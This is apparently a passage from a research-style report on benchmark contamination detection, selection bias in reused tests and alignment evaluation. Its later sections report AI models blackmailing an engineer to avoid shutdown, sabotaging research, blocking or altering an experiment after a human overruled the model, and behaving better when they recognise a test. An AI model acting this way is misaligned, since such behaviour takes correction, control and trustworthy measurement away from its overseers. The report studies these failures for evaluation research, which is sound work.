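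To test Self-Critique, Tao and colleagues added items from two AIME competitions and two sets of logic puzzles to RL training data. The method's average AUROC was 0.70 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 with DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best existing method. When the tester requested an unusual solution without showing the model its first answer, detection fell to near chance, which supports the idea that the first answer matters.

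The test sets were small, though. Each AIME comparison had 15 members and 15 non-members, which gives an AUROC a standard error of about 0.1. The averages are still too high to be due to chance, but the training data contained each planted item two to four times, which makes detection easier.

A further experiment suggests that exposure in pretraining can make contamination from RL harder to detect. Self-Critique scored only 0.59 on GSM8K, which many models have seen in pretraining. It scored 0.88 on the 10% of questions that a perplexity test rated least exposed in pretraining, compared with 0.54 on a random 10%. Contamination from RL may therefore be hardest to detect on old public benchmarks.

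Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, look inside the model instead, so their method requires access to its weights. For each question, another language model writes several similar ones, and the tester blanks out a key piece of information in all of them. LaRA then examines the vectors that the model computes at each layer and makes three measurements:

- how far the blank shifts the vector for the original question, compared with the shifts for the similar questions;
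- how closely the direction of that shift matches their average direction;
- how much the vector varies when the blanked question is reworded.

The first measurement is a standardised difference. If the blank shifts the original question by 12 units and the similar questions by an average of 8, with a standard deviation of 2, the result is (12 − 8) / 2 = 2. The researchers expect a memorised question to shift more when information is removed and to vary less when only the wording changes. LaRA compares all three measurements with those of questions known to be clean, then averages the results over the layers.

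Gwak and colleagues tested LaRA and Self-Critique on three models that other groups had trained with RL, using 30 training problems from each model as members and the 30 problems of AIME 2026 as non-members. LaRA's AUROC was 0.80 for LIMR, 0.63 for Eurus and 0.54 for an Olmo model. Self-Critique's was 0.44, 0.70 and 0.42 respectively, so neither method worked on all three models.

The two sets also differed in ways unrelated to RL. Before any RL, the base model behind Eurus, given five attempts at each problem, solved 8 of the 30 members but only one of the 30 AIME problems. One member printed as an example is a simple percentage question. A test could separate these sets by difficulty, or by what the model remembered from pretraining.

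As a check, Gwak and colleagues continued the RL of Eurus and LIMR and tested them on logic puzzles, with members and non-members from the same source. LaRA scored between 0.62 and 0.72 for Eurus and between 0.78 and 0.82 for LIMR. This is better evidence that LaRA can detect RL data, at least in small training sets. It is less clear why LaRA works, because in the paper's analysis of LIMR, members' shifts were less aligned with those of similar questions, whereas the detection score treats closer alignment as a sign of contamination.

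### Detection after large-scale post-training

Zhang and colleagues designed WildTrace to test detection under realistic conditions. They post-trained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models with SFT, DPO and RL on the large datasets described earlier. Before each stage, they randomly set aside 250 examples from each of four tasks as non-members. They then picked 250 members per task from the examples that remained in training. For RL, they chose members only from prompts whose responses received different scores, since only such prompts affect a GRPO update.

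The paper describes a single sequence of training stages, but its appendix lists AI2's own SFT and DPO models as the starting points for DPO and RL. So the results are best read as three separate tests. They do not show how well a tester could detect SFT data after DPO or RL.

Zhang and colleagues also ran blind baselines, which are classifiers given the texts but not the model. If a blind classifier can separate members from non-members, the two sets differ in content, and a membership test could succeed without detecting a trace of training. The table gives the average of the best blind result for each task alongside the AUROC of Min-K%++, which had the highest overall average of the 12 methods.

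| Stage | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following | General questions | Average | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.510 | 0.610 | 0.583 | 0.618 | 0.580 | 0.53 |
| DPO | 0.504 | 0.543 | 0.473 | 0.544 | 0.516 | 0.53 |
| RL | 0.529 | 0.437 | 0.528 | 0.470 | 0.491 | 0.52 |

The overall average is 0.529, about the same as the baseline that doesn't use the model, but there is a weak but real signal from SFT. Its score of 0.618 on general questions is well above chance, since the standard error is about 0.026 with 250 items on each side. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test identified 25% of the SFT members on that task. The DPO and RL averages are consistent with guessing.

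Self-Critique, the RL-specific method that Zhang and colleagues included, did no better, averaging 0.50 on the RL data. The highest RL figure from any method was 0.571, on mathematics, but with 12 methods and four tasks, one result that high could be luck. The RL run was also short: at a batch size of 64, its 450 steps would cover about a sixth of the 170,000 prompts, so the model probably trained on each member only once. Several passes might make members easier to detect.

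Many providers of commercial models don't release token probabilities, so outsiders often have even less data to test with. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods that need only the model's text output. One asks the model to supply a missing name, and another to pick the original passage from among paraphrases. On six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all four methods had an AUROC near 0.5. The study inferred membership from publication dates, so some supposed members may never have been in the training data. It also concerned training data in general, not post-training specifically.

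### Why earlier results looked better

Much of the earlier evidence came from small training runs, where each example has more influence on the model. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the effect by fine-tuning Olmo 3 for five passes on 10,000 examples. Min-K% then averaged 0.80, compared with 0.50 for 100,000 examples. A reference model helped, especially with the larger training set, but the best average still fell from 0.83 for 10,000 examples to 0.73 for 100,000. In the full SFT run, on 2.15 million examples, no method with a reference model averaged more than 0.59.

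A test can also look successful because the members and non-members are different kinds of text. In the 10,000-example experiment, perplexity separated coding members from coding non-members with an AUROC of 0.81. When the non-members were general questions instead, the AUROC rose to 0.98. It rose because code is easier to predict than general text, not because the model had learned more about the members. Zhang and colleagues then compared two sets of non-members, one of code and one of general questions. Perplexity separated them with an AUROC of 0.908, although the model had trained on neither.

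This problem affects any study that uses old texts as members and recent texts as non-members, because the texts differ in date, topic and vocabulary. It also affects the choice of threshold. On the coding task in the small experiment, six methods averaged 72% accuracy when the researchers set the threshold using 100 other coding items of known membership. Accuracy was 67% to 69% when they used items from other tasks, and at most 64% when they used no items of known membership. An outside auditor usually has only items from other tasks or none.

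### Why some mathematics data is easy to detect

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched their comparison sets more deliberately. They used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, and covered pretraining, mid-training (continued pretraining on selected, higher-quality text) and post-training. They chose members with the same vocabulary as the non-members and, where possible, the same quality and dates. They dropped any non-member if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. A blind classifier averaged 0.50 on the resulting sets.

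The two best of 18 methods each averaged an AUROC of 0.68, well above the best result in WildTrace. One of them was Zlib, which is among the oldest and simplest. But the average depends heavily on the kind of data. The table gives the average AUROC over the methods that scored at least 0.60 overall.

| Data | Training stage | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K problems | RL | 0.90 |
| GSM8K problems | Mid-training | 0.88 |
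| MATH problems | RL | 0.74 |
| Conversations from WildChat | SFT | 0.62 |
| Multilingual instructions from Aya | SFT | 0.59 |
| Preference data | DPO | 0.50 |
| Academic papers | Pretraining | 0.50 |

The two benchmarks agree more than their overall averages suggest. Shi and colleagues found a weak signal in SFT data and none in preference data, as did WildTrace. The averages differ mainly because of purpose-built mathematics sets, whose members were easier to detect than those of any other kind of data. Repetition alone does not explain this. Each web page in the benchmark appeared nine times in the training data, but the AUROC for web pages was only 0.62, while the MATH problems appeared 1.5 times on average and reached 0.74.

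Much of the signal behind the figure of 0.90 for GSM8K in RL may come from mid-training, when OLMo 2 also trained on GSM8K as ordinary text. The figure may therefore be consistent with the argument that RL leaves little trace. It is still useful to auditors, because many claims about post-training involve GSM8K. Self-Critique, the only method in the comparison designed for RL, averaged 0.47 on the preference and RL data. On the newer Olmo 3 models, the five best methods averaged 0.97 at 7 billion parameters and 0.99 at 32 billion.

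Shi and colleagues show that a mismatch between members and non-members can hide a signal as well as create one. When they replaced the matched members with random ones and left the non-members unchanged, the AUROC on mathematical web pages rose by 0.29 for perplexity and fell by 0.31 for Zlib. An auditor therefore cannot correct for a poorly matched set by assuming it always inflates the result.

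### What a positive or a negative result supports

A test result for a single question is usually weak evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular question was in the training data, and uses a test that flags 8.1% of questions that were in the data and 5% of those that were not. The probability rises to 29% if the test flags the question and falls to 19.5% if it does not.

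Evidence about a whole benchmark can be much stronger than evidence about a single question, because weak signals add up over many questions. If 250 published questions and 250 unpublished ones from the same source gave an AUROC of 0.58, the result would be about three standard errors above chance. That would be good evidence that the model had trained on at least some of the published questions, though it wouldn't identify which. The two sets of questions must be properly matched, which a benchmark's creators could ensure by keeping a random half of the questions private.

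Even a correct positive test result does not show how much contamination raised the score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, measured this by deliberately contaminating models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on reasoning examples alone, and on those examples plus half of the questions from six benchmarks, with answers written by a stronger model. Clean training raised the average score by 11.30 points, to 38.41%. Adding the benchmark questions raised it by a further 8.82 points, to 47.23%. A developer who reported the whole gain of about 20 points would have overstated the benefit of clean training by almost 80%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the contamination added 7.4 points.

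These figures are specific to that experiment and can't be used to correct other models' scores. The effect can also vary with the stage of training. When Wang and colleagues added the benchmark questions to a short RL run instead, they found no significant inflation. RL data may be hard to detect partly because a short run leaves the model with little memory of particular questions. If so, failing to detect that data would also matter less. A longer run with many passes over the data could be different.

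A negative result is informative only if the test would probably have detected any contamination. WildTrace gives little reason to expect detection for DPO or RL data, and only slightly more for SFT data. Wang and colleagues found that later RL generally made contamination from SFT harder to detect, so a test on the finished model may miss it. Most tests also respond to exact wording, as Shi and colleagues point out, so they are poorly suited to finding reworded questions. A developer who reports that a membership test found no contamination should therefore report how many known members the same test detected in similar data, on a model trained at a similar scale.

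## Picking the best result on a reused test

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still get an inflated score. Lambert points out that laboratories use benchmark results to choose the data mix, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the checkpoint they release, so those benchmarks are no longer held-out tests. Searches of the training data and membership tests can't reveal this problem, because they only look for test questions that the model was trained on.

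Reusing a test to pick the best version of a model inflates the score in two ways. First, every score is partly luck, and the version with the highest score has usually been luckier than the rest. Second, developers who keep adjusting a model in response to its test results can fit it to peculiarities of that test. This happens more slowly but can do more damage.

### Luck in the best of many scores

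Suppose a developer tests 150 equally good versions of a model, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best score will be about 2.6 points too high. This overstatement grows slowly with the number of versions, so even with ten, the best score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. In one study of automated AI researchers, the best result came from roughly 150 versions.

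In the invented example, independent experts measured a gain of 5 points in a single run. If the developer had instead picked the highest-scoring of ten equally good runs, and the experts' scores had random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 3 of the 5 points would be due to luck.

In practice, versions differ in quality, so picking the one with the best score is still worthwhile. If true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 150 versions will score about 3.7 points above average. Half of that lead will reflect better quality, by the same formula that applied to random errors in a proxy score. Noise is also rarely independent across versions. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run give similar answers, so testing 150 of them offers fewer chances of a lucky score than testing 150 separate runs.

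### Run-to-run noise

If a model has an average accuracy of p on a test with n questions, the standard error of one run is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 9 points on a test with 30 questions and 2.2 points on one with 500. Some of this error comes from which questions are on the test, and some from randomness in the model's answers. Averaging repeated runs of the same test reduces only the second part.

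Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek ten times on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 for *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. At that accuracy, the binomial formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points for a single run. Because the squares of the separate errors add up to the square of the total, about 6.7 points come from the choice of questions. Averaging ten runs cuts the 4.8 points to 1.5 but leaves the 6.7 unchanged. When two models are compared, some of the question error cancels out if they tend to fail the same problems.

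Larger tests and repeated sampling give steadier scores. Lambert reports the run-to-run standard deviations that AI2 measured on 14 models while developing Olmo 3. They include 0.22 points for MMLU (a broad knowledge test), 1.48 for GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) and 0.54 for AIME 2024 when averaged over 32 answers per problem. The table shows how many points each of these would add to the best score among several equally good versions. The last column uses the 4.8 points for a single run of the DeepSeek model.

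| Versions tested | MMLU | AIME 2024, 32 answers per problem | GPQA | AIME 2024, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| 150 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 |

Lambert's rule of thumb is to treat a gap of about one point between two companies' announced scores as noise. That threshold is too low if one of the companies chose its model by its GPQA score.

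Developers can get more results to choose from by varying the evaluation settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that varying the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, changed scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed AIME scores by up to 8 points. A developer who picks the best of several settings for the new model but tries only one for the old will overstate the gain from post-training, even if there was none.

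### Gains that shrank when others repeated the tests

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested published models under common conditions, running each AIME test ten times. The Open-RS models were trained from the small DeepSeek model, and their developers had reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other benchmarks. In the new tests, the best of the three Open-RS models scored 2.6 points above the starting model on AIME 2024, a difference of less than one standard error.

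That gain probably shrank less because of luck than because the original comparison tested the starting model under less favourable conditions. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the original Open-RS scores as averages over 32 answers per problem, which would leave less than a point of run-to-run noise.

The table gives the change in average accuracy after RL, in percentage points, for six of the retested models.

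| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | DeepSeek, 1.5 billion | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| FastCuRL | DeepSeek, 1.5 billion | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek, 1.5 billion | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 |

DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero improved about equally on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, so their gains look real. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved only on AIME 2024, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting. Developers may have chosen those two models by their AIME 2024 scores, but the pattern could have other causes. Their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had memorised some of the 2024 problems, and it scored only 8.7% on the 2025 problems, which may be too hard for a modest improvement to show. Hochlehnert and colleagues also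 conclude that FastCuRL's gain did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025. That seems too harsh, because its 4.7-point gain there is more than twice the standard error from run-to-run noise.

Models trained by SFT on reasoning from stronger models held up better. OpenThinker improved by about 18 points on both competitions. Its successor, OpenThinker2, scored 22.5 points higher than OpenThinker on AIME 2024 but lower on OlympiadBench (46.9% compared with 55.6%), which its announcement had not covered. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that the developers selected training data that suited the benchmarks they reported.

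### How adaptation builds up

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how an analyst can overfit a test without training on it. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no classifier could be expected to score above 50% on new examples. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout, and combined 500 of them into a classifier.

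The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout and about 50% on fresh data. Each attribute that passed the check had a chance correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels. One such attribute is almost useless alone, but 500 together give a signal of about 7.6 against noise of about 22 (the square root of 500), which is enough for 63% accuracy on the holdout. Picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 random classifiers would have overstated accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

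A developer can also overfit to a benchmark by keeping each change to the prompt or training data that slightly raises the score. Many of those changes will have helped only by chance, and the gains can add up on that benchmark without helping anywhere else.

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that controls the analyst's access to the holdout. For each classifier, it compares the training score with the holdout score. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. It can do this a fixed number of times before it stops answering. With a threshold of 4 points, it prevented the false gain in the random data, and in a second experiment it still let the analyst find attributes that really predicted the label.

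The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer will be within a chosen distance of the true value until the budget runs out. The holdout needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of queries, so a large one could in principle answer an enormous number of them. But the proven bound requires far more examples than language-model benchmarks have. For 1,000 queries, a budget of ten and answers within 5 points at 95% confidence, it requires about 70 million. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the bound's constants for direct use, and used looser settings in their own experiments.

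### Releasing only clear improvements

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competitions. If a new score beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, the leaderboard shows it rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the leaderboard repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point and a previous best of 70%, the leaderboard shows 70% for a submission that scores 70.6% and 71% for one that scores 71.4%.

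The rule works because a score between 0 and 100% can rise by a full point at most 100 times, however many entries the participant submits. For k submissions and n test examples, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best score shown is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow as fast as √(k/n). They show the difference with an attack that submits random answers, keeps the sets that score above 50% and combines them by majority vote. On 4,000 test labels, the attack strongly inflated the score on an ordinary leaderboard but had little effect on the Ladder.

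A real competition on Kaggle showed much less damage. It had 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, and Kaggle kept a second set of 8,400 examples for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting, even though the public leaderboard did not use the Ladder. They suggest that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect applying the rule themselves.

That explanation is weaker for language models, which developers usually score on many tasks at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that the protection weakens as the number of criteria grows, and demonstrates the vulnerability with deliberate attacks on four language-model benchmarks. It does not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

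### Image benchmarks and language benchmarks

Years of reuse did little harm to the main image benchmarks. When Recht and colleagues tested existing models on new images, accuracy fell, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had mostly been fitting the old test, the newer models should have lost their lead on the new images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier study of small images, reached a similar conclusion but left language modelling as an open question.

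Language benchmarks may share some of this resilience. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites work showing that a test is harder to exploit when each question has many possible answers, as mathematics problems do. Large gains on large tests are also unlikely to be luck.

But ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 images, so the standard error of a score near 75% is only about 0.2 points, compared with about 8 for 30 AIME problems. Language-model developers can also read the model's wrong answers, which give them much more information than a score does, and write training examples to correct those errors.

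The AIME results show how a ranking can change. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and four models based on it. One of the four, LIMR, ranked first of the five on AIME 2024 and last on AIME 2025, but all five scored within 3 points of one another on the 2025 problems, so their order there means little. The image results are good evidence that heavy reuse need not ruin a benchmark, but they do not justify trusting small differences in score on small language tests.

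### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by votes. A user enters a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The leaderboard converts these votes into scores, and a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Users enter new prompts every day, so the test is harder to memorise than a fixed set of questions, but providers can still choose which model to publish.

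*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that providers did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. To measure the effect of submitting several variants, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

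In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes how much this matters. It argues that the two identical models' confidence intervals overlapped, so their scores did not really differ. It also objects to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by 50 to 100 points, because the researchers themselves chose how much the models varied. LMArena estimates that the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, and that this bias would shrink as new votes came in. It adds that any provider may test several variants.

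The two scores are consistent with noise, as LMArena says, but picking the highest score favours variants that got lucky. The intervals were about 20 points either way. If they were 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, which is plausible with more votes. Luck therefore probably adds between 10 and 20 points, which is well below the simulation's figures but enough to change a model's rank.

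Fresh votes reduce this bias but don't remove it if the old votes stay in the score. With 3,000 votes from private testing and 2,000 new ones, an 11-point bias would fall to about 7. If a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark scores as provisional until they had 2,000 fresh votes.

New votes cannot correct for a variant that suits Arena's users better than other people. In a statement reported by The Decoder, LMArena defended optimising for the preferences of millions of people as "a positive thing". That is reasonable if the claim is about what those people prefer. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in SFT from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a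 language model. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the same training would raise a score on the Arena itself.

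## Alignment training that resembles its own test

A model that has overfitted a coding benchmark can still solve those coding problems, and users soon discover where it fails. Alignment tests are harder to interpret because developers use them to judge whether a model is disposed to deceive people or sabotage their work in any situation it might meet. Nobody can list all of those situations, so developers build a few artificial ones and treat the model's behaviour there as a sample. Training on similar situations can correct the behaviour in the sample without changing it elsewhere.

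Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in each of ten kinds of situation, and the developer tests only one kind. The 20% result is accurate for all ten. If training removes the fault only in the tested kind, the result falls to zero while the average over all ten falls to 18%. The developer can then no longer use the test to detect the fault in the other nine.

### Training on scenarios like the test

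*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic encountered this problem. In 2025 the company published tests of "agentic misalignment", in which a model using tools on its own can protect itself or its assigned goal by doing something wrong. In the best-known test, the model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the same research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

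Almost all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think this left a gap, so in unfamiliar agent settings the models relied on what they had learned in pretraining about AI characters, including those in science fiction. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

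In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged its rate of misaligned actions over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the tests, and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had resisted the temptation to misbehave. This training reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%.

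They then had the model write the training responses with extra instructions to weigh its uncertainty, respect rules, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers deleted these instructions before training, so the model learned to respond that way without them. In the new responses, the model made the same choices but gave more attention to the ethical reasons. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data cut it to about 1%. The differences between types of response remained when the researchers limited each dataset to 8,000 examples, so the amount of data did not cause them.

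Training on scenarios like the three tests did not improve results on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. A developer who looked only at the three tests would have seen misaligned actions almost disappear.

### Training on advice to users

The most efficient dataset consisted of scenarios in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and none gave the model itself a chance to misbehave. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants automated defences to act more widely without human approval. Claude discusses the risks but leaves the decision to the people responsible.

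| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, ethical reasoning | 29 million | about 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the data. It also produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the automated assessment. So two models scored almost the same on the three tests, and only the additional assessment showed that one had improved more broadly.

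The unfamiliar setting alone did not produce this result. Claude drafted a response to each request for advice, then rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate on the three tests was 19%, barely below the starting point. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from examples of it. That is plausible, but the model may also have learned from the rewritten responses a more general habit of setting out the options before acting, and the experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

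The advice data were also more similar to the tests than they look. To generate them, the researchers started with a summary of the behaviour that worried them, which was a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. The data therefore addressed the same fault as the tests, though in different situations. The researchers also tried many versions of their datasets, so the best result on the three tests may be partly luck, though luck cannot explain a fall from 22% to 1%.

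Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Of these, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer safety training and no test-like scenarios. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4 because the two released models also differ in size and other parts of their training.

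Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5 itself, that score is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. It is stronger evidence for the later models, although their pretraining data may include articles about the test. The experimental models did not have this problem, because their pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios.

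### When direct training makes sense

Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train a model on the kind of situation used in a test when the fault is narrow, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak (a wording that gets round a model's refusals). If a phrase makes a model give dangerous instructions, the developer can train it to refuse requests that contain the phrase, then test it on new requests of that kind. That test covers nearly everything the developer claims to have fixed.

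They see blackmail as different because it is one sign of a much broader failure. But developers may not know in advance which faults are narrow. The jailbreak that seems narrow could reflect a general weakness to persuasion, and training against one phrase would then hide that weakness. A developer can check by leaving several related jailbreaks out of training. If their success rates fall along with that of the trained one, the training has had a broader effect. If they don't, the developer can still claim to have fixed the one jailbreak.

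### Reciting the constitution or acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on generated documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AI characters that behave well. An earlier Anthropic model learned about reward-model errors through the same technique. With a large set of documents and many stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

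A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared their experimental models on factual questions about the constitution, open-ended questions about values, and the blackmail test. Models that recalled more facts also did better on the other two measures. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had "somewhat" internalised the content.

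The correlation alone doesn't establish that, because the models differed in how much constitutional text they had trained on, and more text could improve recall and behaviour separately. The fall in the blackmail rate is stronger evidence, because the constitution does not discuss the test scenarios and the later fine-tuning used only ordinary chat data. A model that had merely memorised the text should have kept blackmailing as often as before.

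Other results suggest that the models had only partly absorbed the constitution. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. RL also improved factual recall without improving scores on open-ended alignment questions, so knowing the document better does not necessarily change a model's behaviour.

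### Tests built by the developer

Anthropic trained these models, wrote the constitution, designed the tests and ran the automated assessment. A failure its researchers did not think of could therefore be missing from both the training and the evaluation. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a finite set of failures and that they cannot rule out harmful autonomous actions in other situations. They ran most experiments on small and medium-sized Claude models. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

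A later paper, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), reports new problems found in simulated workplaces. The team includes researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In one simulation, an AI agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment and the project lead has overruled it. Claude Opus 4.5, which has a perfect score on the blackmail test, blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs.

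The model told the team each time, so its fault was milder than blackmail or secret sabotage. The researchers had also refined the scenario against Opus 4.5 until it produced interesting failures, so 8 in 20 does not estimate how often the model would do this at work. But the result does show that a model can score perfectly on the older test and still be ready to override people in a new situation.

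### Recognising the test

A model can also do well on an alignment test because it recognises the test and behaves better than it would in real use. This needs two things to happen. The model must suspect a test, which is evaluation awareness, and the suspicion must change what it does. Let p be the share of test responses in which the model suspects a test, a its rate of good behaviour in those responses, and b its rate in the others. The test result is then

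pa + (1 − p)b

A model may suspect a test in a share p of its test responses, behaving well at rate a when it does and rate b when it doesn't. If it never suspects a test in real use, and otherwise behaves there as it does in the unsuspecting responses, its true rate is b and the test overstates it by p(a − b). If a model always recognises tests but would behave the same without recognising them, a equals b and the test doesn't overstate its safety. If recognition makes the model behave worse, the test understates its safety.

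Post-training can raise p. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined part of the RL that produced the reasoning model o3. This part aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. It included no alignment tasks, yet the share of responses on alignment tests whose written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. If a − b stayed at 50 points, that rise alone would improve the test result by 9.3 points, with no improvement in real use.

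The actual effect may be smaller. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a study by the AI company Goodfire and UK AISI, tested open-weight models on about 19 safety benchmarks. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports that 3% to 6% of responses in that study mentioned a possible evaluation, and that these refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about 1 point. The effect could be larger if models also respond to suspicions they don't write down.

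### Awareness through the stages of Olmo 3

The Goodfire and UK AISI study also found that stated awareness nearly doubled between two versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model. The only difference between the versions is about three additional weeks of RL with checkable answers. Because AI2 publishes intermediate checkpoints, Bharadwaj and Kirk could look for the point in training when the awareness appeared. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 harmful requests, sampled eight responses to each, and had a language model flag any reasoning that mentioned a possible test.

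At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's reasoning mentioned a test. Awareness of being tested was much more common during SFT and dropped sharply after DPO. It rose again during RL, by about half on average and by more on the most realistic of the five benchmarks.

Copying explains the rise during SFT. The model learned from responses written by DeepSeek-R1, and 21% of the ones written for safety prompts mentioned a possible test. The later rise must have another cause, because in RL the model learns from its own responses. AI2 did not release those responses, so Bharadwaj and Kirk could not search them for the cause.

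The drop in evaluation awareness after DPO is harder to explain. In the preference data, 8% of the preferred responses mentioned a test, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that awareness fell because 8% is still well below the 21% in the SFT data. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* objects that DPO trains on the difference between preferred and rejected responses, which should have raised awareness. The objection seems right, so some other difference between the responses may have caused the drop.

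*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) traced the same stages with 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. The table gives the percentage of responses in which the paper's judge found any sign of evaluation awareness.

| Stage | Olmo 3, 7 billion | Olmo 3, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| After SFT | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| After DPO | 2.5 | 3.8 |
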